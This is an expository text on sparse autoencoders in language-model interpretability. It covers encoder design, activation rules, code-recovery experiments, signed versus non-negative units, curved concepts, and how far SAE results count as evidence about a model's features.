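If a language model stores many rare features in a dense residual stream, as superposition implies, a sparse code computed from that stream might separate them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have tested this mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They collect activation vectors from one layer of a trained model and train a small second network to convert each vector into a sparse code and reconstruct the vector from it.

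### Sparse coding in a single pass

The basic SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Wᵀx + c)

x′ = Dz + b

Here x is the activation vector, z is its code and the columns of D are the dictionary, which usually has many more columns than x has entries. Training adjusts W, D, b and c together to minimise

½ ‖x − x′‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

This is Hoyer's objective for non-negative sparse coding, except that the data and the dictionary may contain negative numbers. To find z, Hoyer solved an optimisation problem for each input, while an SAE computes it in one pass through its encoder. This is called amortised inference, because training the encoder once replaces a separate optimisation for each later input.

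*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) derives the encoder from the optimisation that it replaces. Every activity starts at zero, and a single step then reduces the reconstruction error. With a step size of 1, this gives each unit a score, u = Dᵀ(x − b), which measures how well its pattern matches the input. The unit's activity is then the non-negative z that minimises ½(z − u)² plus the penalty. An SAE does the same, but learns W and c freely instead of copying them from the dictionary.

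The sparsity rule determines the activation function. With an L1 penalty, the best value for a unit with score u is u − λ, or zero if that is negative, which is a ReLU with a threshold. If the penalty is instead a fixed amount λ for each active unit, keeping a unit at u adds λ to the loss and setting it to zero adds u²/2, so the unit should stay active only if u exceeds √(2λ). This is the JumpReLU function. If at most k units may be active, the best choice keeps the k largest scores, which is the TopK rule. The table applies the three rules to scores of (2, 0.7, 0.1, −1.5).

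| Sparsity rule | Activation function | Code |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.5 | ReLU with a threshold | (1.5, 0.2, 0, 0) |
| Cost of 0.5 per active unit | JumpReLU | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| At most 2 active units | TopK | (2, 0.7, 0, 0) |

A single step leaves out most of the competition between units. In the earlier example of a two-pixel patch (2, 0), with patterns (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) and λ = 0.2, the best code was (1.8, 0). One step from zero gives (1.8, 1.4), because it computes the second unit's value without subtracting the part of the patch that the first unit accounts for. A trained encoder can avoid this particular error by giving the first pixel zero weight in the second unit's input. With more patterns than dimensions, there may be no choice of weights that is good enough.

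### From word vectors to language models

The method is older than current language models. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that occur near it. The individual numbers, or dimensions, are usually hard to interpret. Researchers measure how interpretable a dimension is with a word intrusion task, in which people see several words that score highly on that dimension and one that does not, and try to pick out the intruder. If the words are "one, two, three, elephant", the intruder is easy to find.

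*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reviews the early results. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues applied a form of non-negative sparse coding to word vectors. The share of correct choices was 92%, compared with 46% for singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis that gives dense, signed codes. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse versions of existing embeddings, which raised accuracy from 57% to 71% and agreement between the people doing the task from 70% to 77%.

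Murphy's codes were both sparser and non-negative, so the rise to 92% doesn't show which property helped. Their dimensions were easier for people to interpret, but they predicted human behaviour and brain scans only about as well as the dense codes did.

In 2023, groups led by Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham applied SAEs to the internal activations of language models. Later SAEs had units that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, to flattering phrases and to Hebrew script. Klindt and colleagues describe much of this evidence as qualitative, meaning that researchers looked at what activated a unit and judged whether the pattern made sense.

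### Why a sparse code might find the right features

Klindt and colleagues argue in three steps that SAE-like methods should recover the features a network uses, not just a convenient description of its activity.

The first step concerns the network, which turns an image into a vector y. Suppose that hidden variables z, such as which objects are present, generate the image. Both stages are nonlinear, but a theorem by Patrik Reizinger and colleagues shows that, for networks trained to classify, the two together can still be linear, so that y = Φz. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with a vision network. The sum of its vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball is close to its vector for a picture of both. Ten further examples gave the same result, but adding the pictures' pixels instead did not.

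Once the relation is linear, the second step is a compressed sensing problem. If few of the hidden variables are active at a time, sparse coding can recover them from y even when there are more variables than dimensions, within the recovery bounds described earlier.

The third step is an indirect check of whether the true variables have been recovered, since nobody knows what they are in a real network. Klindt and colleagues assume that a true feature is easier to interpret than a mixture of features. If so, mixing the units should lower their average score on tasks like word intrusion, while reordering them should leave it unchanged, and a high score would be a sign that the units match the true variables.

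The theorem in the first step assumes that the network has reached the best possible solution to its training task. It also assumes that there are as many dimensions as variables, and that the variables lie on the surface of a sphere, where most variables are typically non-zero. The second step needs more variables than dimensions, with most variables at zero. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge both mismatches. The theorems therefore support each step separately, but no single proof covers the case that matters for language models.

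A purely additive code also loses information about which features belong to the same object. Adding vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same total for a blue triangle and a red square as for a red triangle and a blue square. A network that can tell these scenes apart must represent more than the four features in the sum.

The check has a weakness because what people find interpretable depends on context. The intruder in "apple, orange, android" is "android" if the subject is fruit and "orange" if it is operating systems.

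### Testing recovery when the answer is known

According to Klindt and colleagues, Charles O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2025 that the simple SAE encoder cannot match the code recovery that compressed sensing guarantees when each input's code is optimised separately. This shortfall is called the amortisation gap. Encoders with an extra layer of computation recovered the codes better.

The earlier example of three patterns in two dimensions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that one pattern is present at a time, with a strength anywhere between 0 and 10. Minimising the L1 norm recovers whichever pattern is present. In a ReLU encoder, the third unit must output zero for the first two patterns at every strength up to 10. Because the third pattern lies between them, any weights and threshold that achieve this also make the unit output zero for its own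 pattern whenever the strength is below about 7.1. TopK with k = 1 avoids this problem because it compares the units' scores with each other, and the right unit always scores highest.

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) separated the encoder's errors from the dictionary's. They made artificial data from known features, with a few active at a time, and compressed the features with a random matrix. They paired each learned unit with one true feature and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 means complete recovery up to order and scale.

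With the true dictionary, per-input optimisation achieved almost perfect recovery once the number of dimensions passed about 2K ln(N/K), where K of the N features are active. For 100 features with 10 active, that is about 46 dimensions. SAEs also improved with more dimensions but levelled off at correlations between 0.2 and 0.5.

This comparison gives the per-input method an advantage, because the SAEs had to learn their dictionaries. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced only the encoder, which hardly changed the scores.

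| How the code was computed | Dictionary | Typical correlation with the true code |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input optimisation | True | 0.95 or more |
| Per-input optimisation | Learned by alternating steps | 0.75–0.95 with few features |
| Per-input optimisation | Taken from an SAE | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE encoder | Taken from the same SAE | 0.15–0.4 |

A better encoder can't correct for a dictionary that contains the wrong patterns. Suppose the true patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the SAE has learned (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The only exact code for (1, 0) is 0.625 of each learned pattern. Optimisation finds this code without error, but the code still uses two units for one feature.

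The SAEs' patterns had about the right length but pointed in the wrong directions. When 10 of 5,000 features were active, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 units per input, and only about 1% of them matched an active feature. A TopK SAE activated the right number of units, but only 3% were correct. The encoder and dictionary learn together, so when the encoder activates the wrong units, the dictionary learns from the wrong examples.

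With 100 features, TopK gave a correlation of 0.87 in one experiment but 0.35 to 0.45 in another. Starting alternating steps from the better TopK dictionary brought the score to 0.94 in 5 rounds, compared with about 50 rounds from a random start. An SAE can therefore be a useful starting point even when its own code is not the final answer.

The alternating method, which is essentially that of Olshausen and Field, also failed with many features, and its score fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, because with 5,000 training examples and 10 active features in each, every feature appeared only about five times. But lack of data cannot explain the SAEs' failure at small scale. With 100 features, increasing the examples from 100 to 1,000 raised the alternating method's score from about 0.5 to 0.98, while ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed below 0.5 even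 with 100,000 examples.

Some SAEs may have performed worse than they could have because their sparsity penalty was weak. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained them with a penalty of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for per-input optimisation. In the tests with 100 features, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs left about 90% of their units active, so their codes were barely sparse. The researchers varied the penalty for per-input optimisation and reached the same conclusion, but this doesn't show how well SAEs would have done with a stronger penalty.

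Another test measured how well classifiers could tell whether a feature was strong when it appeared in new combinations with other familiar features. During training, that feature appeared only with the first half of the others, and in the test only with the second half. With up to 500 features, a classifier using the alternating method's codes was right 92% of the time, compared with 83% for a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the compressed activations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the probe.

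The differences were much smaller on real language models. Across eight text classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, average accuracy was 95.8% with the alternating method, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with a probe on the raw activations. These tests did not hold out any combinations of concepts, and the model's true features are unknown. The results show that per-input optimisation is practical with 16,384 units, but they do not establish that it finds those features.

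### One signed unit or two non-negative units

Most SAEs have non-negative codes, although the activations they reconstruct can be positive or negative. If "male" and "female" lie in opposite directions, a non-negative SAE needs a separate unit for each. Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits one concept into two and wastes part of the dictionary. Their alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the k activities with the largest magnitudes, whether positive or negative. For the scores in the earlier table, with k = 2, it gives (2, 0, 0, −1.5).

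They trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs on four language models. In pairs of sentences that differed only in "man" or "woman", one AbsTopK unit was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". AbsTopK also reconstructed the activations more accurately at most levels of sparsity.

The researchers then used the learned directions to make two models safer, and compared the results with those from difference in means. This method obtains a direction from labelled examples by subtracting the average activation for one set from the average for a contrasting set. In this table, knowledge is the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and safety is the score on HarmBench, which tests responses to harmful requests. Higher is better for both.

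| Method | Qwen3-4B, knowledge | Qwen3-4B, safety | Gemma2-2B, knowledge | Gemma2-2B, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 77.3 | 17.0 | 52.2 | 19.0 |
| TopK | 75.2 | 78.2 | 49.1 | 69.8 |
| AbsTopK | 75.9 | 81.3 | 51.3 | 70.2 |
| Difference in means | 75.8 | 80.6 | 51.0 | 70.8 |

AbsTopK did better than TopK on all four scores and about as well as the method that needs labels. Zhu and colleagues report that, across a wider set of tasks, it was the best of the three SAEs in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven. Its advantage was most consistent in removing spurious correlations, such as a link between gender and profession, where it won on every model and layer.

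In their comparison, all the SAEs had the same number of units. But a signed unit can either add or subtract its pattern, so a signed dictionary offers twice as many directions as a non-negative one of the same size. In *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison by giving the signed SAE 16,384 units and the non-negative one 32,768. Each signed unit outputs zero when its input is within a learned range around zero, and a positive or negative value otherwise.

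They tested the signed SAE and its larger counterpart at three places in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, with about 64 units active. The signed SAE explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 percentage points more of the variance than the larger one. Its share of dead units, which never become active, was 35 to 82 percentage points lower.

Those dead units weaken the comparison. For one layer of Pythia-1B, about 74% of the larger SAE's units were dead, which left it with roughly 8,600 working units, fewer than the signed SAE had. The result shows that the signed version used its dictionary better, but not that one signed unit can generally replace two working non-negative ones. Allowing signed activations also did not guarantee better reconstruction. For the same layer, the signed AbsTopK SAE explained 67% of the variance, while the non-negative gated SAE explained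 71%.

Wieciech and colleagues calculate that a signed unit needs three parameters in addition to the 2,048 that describe its direction. By this count, signed units save parameters if more than about 0.3% of features come in opposite pairs. This is a good argument for using signed units to make a dictionary compact, but it doesn't show that the units are interpretable, because the two sides of a unit may be unrelated.

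Wieciech and colleagues tested this with 150 signed units that were active in both directions. Two language models judged the texts that activated each side and were not told which method had produced them. They found a clear opposition in only 1.5% of the units on which they agreed, and in none of the random pairings. About 64% of the units combined unrelated things, compared with 65% of the random pairings. AbsTopK units were similar, at 59%. One exception contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plurals.

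The strongest evidence for keeping non-negative units separate is that the training objective rewards putting two features in one unit if they rarely occur together, whether or not a person would call them opposites. This saves capacity in the same way as letting two rare features share one dimension in superposition, or one cortical neuron signal two unrelated features. But an SAE that combines features this way undoes some of the separation that researchers wanted from it.

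Separate units can also fit features that are only roughly opposite. If the "male" and "female" directions are 150 degrees apart, the best shared axis leaves an error of about a quarter of each feature's length, while two units can match both exactly. One active member of a non-negative pair incurs the same activity penalty as one signed unit, so the penalty does not favour either arrangement. The energy rule for choosing between one channel and an ON–OFF pair therefore has no equivalent here.

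Interventions on the language models gave more support to signed units. Wieciech and colleagues pushed a model's activations in either direction along a unit's pattern and recorded how the probability of each possible next token changed. A score of 1 means the two pushes had exactly opposite effects. Signed units averaged 0.83, while random directions scored between −0.35 and −0.49, because pushing either way mostly disrupted the model. Pairs of nearly opposite non-negative units also scored below zero.

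A signed unit may therefore work well enough for changing a model's behaviour, even when its positive and negative values have no common meaning. Separate non-negative units are easier to defend as a way to read what the model represents, although they require a larger dictionary.

### Curved and related features

Signed and non-negative SAEs both treat a feature as a direction that is more or less active, but some concepts form loops or curved surfaces, which researchers call manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined activations from the 19th layer of Llama-3.1-8B while varying one concept at a time. The days of the week formed a loop, and colours formed a curved surface with hue running around it. Moving an activation gradually from one point to another, for example from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", changed the model's predictions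 smoothly, so the shapes affect its behaviour.

A loop in a plane needs only two signed units, one for each coordinate. Non-negative units need at least three, because combinations of two patterns reach only the wedge between them. An SAE can also use seven units, one for each day of the week. Only one of these has to be active at a time, so more of the active units that TopK allows are left for everything else in the text. Sparsity can therefore favour cutting a continuous concept into pieces.

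Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens and counted the units each needed to rebuild a shape. The count was well above the number of dimensions the shape occupies. The SAEs had spread each concept over many partly redundant units, a pattern the researchers call dilution. When the concept was calendar years, some units responded to a particular final digit, and so were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to a decade. Each unit covered part of the range and overlapped with others, much like neurons with overlapping tuning curves.

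No single unit of this kind represents the concept, but a group may. The researchers looked for groups by modelling which units tend to be active together and which to exclude each other. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one they had not looked for, which tracked the uncertainty of scientific measurements. They regard the method as a workaround, since units that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

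Related features cause another problem, called feature absorption, even when each is a single direction. If one concept always implies another, as "elephant" implies "animal", an SAE can reduce its total activity by building "animal" into its elephant unit. The "animal" unit then stays silent for elephants, and someone reading only that unit would conclude that the model had not represented an animal. Hoyer's network lowered its penalty in the same way when it learned double bars.

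In images, features are also related across space. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* that a standard SAE treats each small patch of an image separately. Shuffling the patches would leave its objective unchanged, although an object usually covers several neighbouring patches. The objective therefore doesn't favour a unit that covers a whole staircase over one that covers scattered bits of it.

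Their alternative divides each patch's code into two parts. The first part pays a penalty for differing from its neighbours,

Σ wᵢⱼ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

where sᵢ is that part of the code for patch i, and wᵢⱼ is greater than zero for neighbours. The second part represents local details such as edges and small objects. On artificial data with known concepts, this spatial SAE recovered them better than standard SAEs in 288 of 300 settings. The data had the same two-part structure that the method assumes, which gave it an advantage. It also produced more coherent units on DINOv2, a real vision model, but rebuilt fine detail less accurately.

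### Evidence about the model and evidence about the tool

An SAE's code is sparse and non-negative by design. When an SAE works, it shows that a model's activations have a fairly accurate sparse description in some dictionary. This is evidence that the activations are a sparse signal, in the sense used for images and sounds. It does not show whether the model's own units are often silent, or suggest that artificial networks developed non-negative codes on their own.

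Accurate reconstruction is also weak evidence that the units match the model's features. Researchers often put the rebuilt vector back into the model and measure how much its predictions worsen. If they worsen only slightly, the code has kept the information the model uses, but a dictionary whose units are mixtures of features can keep it too. Units that look interpretable are not decisive either. Zhu and colleagues left out automated interpretability scores because other researchers had questioned their reliability, citing a paper whose title says that SAEs can interpret randomly initialised transformers. If an untrained network yields units that look meaningful, the meaning may come from patterns in the text.

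Interventions provide better evidence about the model. If changing the model's activations along one unit's direction alters the output in a specific way, and random changes of the same size do not, then the model uses that direction. But the direction may not be a basic unit of the model's computation, because a step along a curve, such as one that represents the days of the week, can also have a specific effect.

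Failure is just as hard to interpret. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data made of sparse features in fixed directions, and the SAEs still missed most of the features. A poor result on a language model therefore cannot refute the idea that the model's features are sparse and linear.

SAEs that start from different random weights often learn different units from the same data. Klindt and colleagues suggest that imperfect optimisation causes this, while Bhalla and colleagues argue that there may be several equally good ways to divide up a curved concept. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by comparing groups of units across training runs. Two runs that divide the same curve differently should still have groups that reconstruct the same shape, so if the shapes differ, at least one SAE has failed to capture what the model represents.
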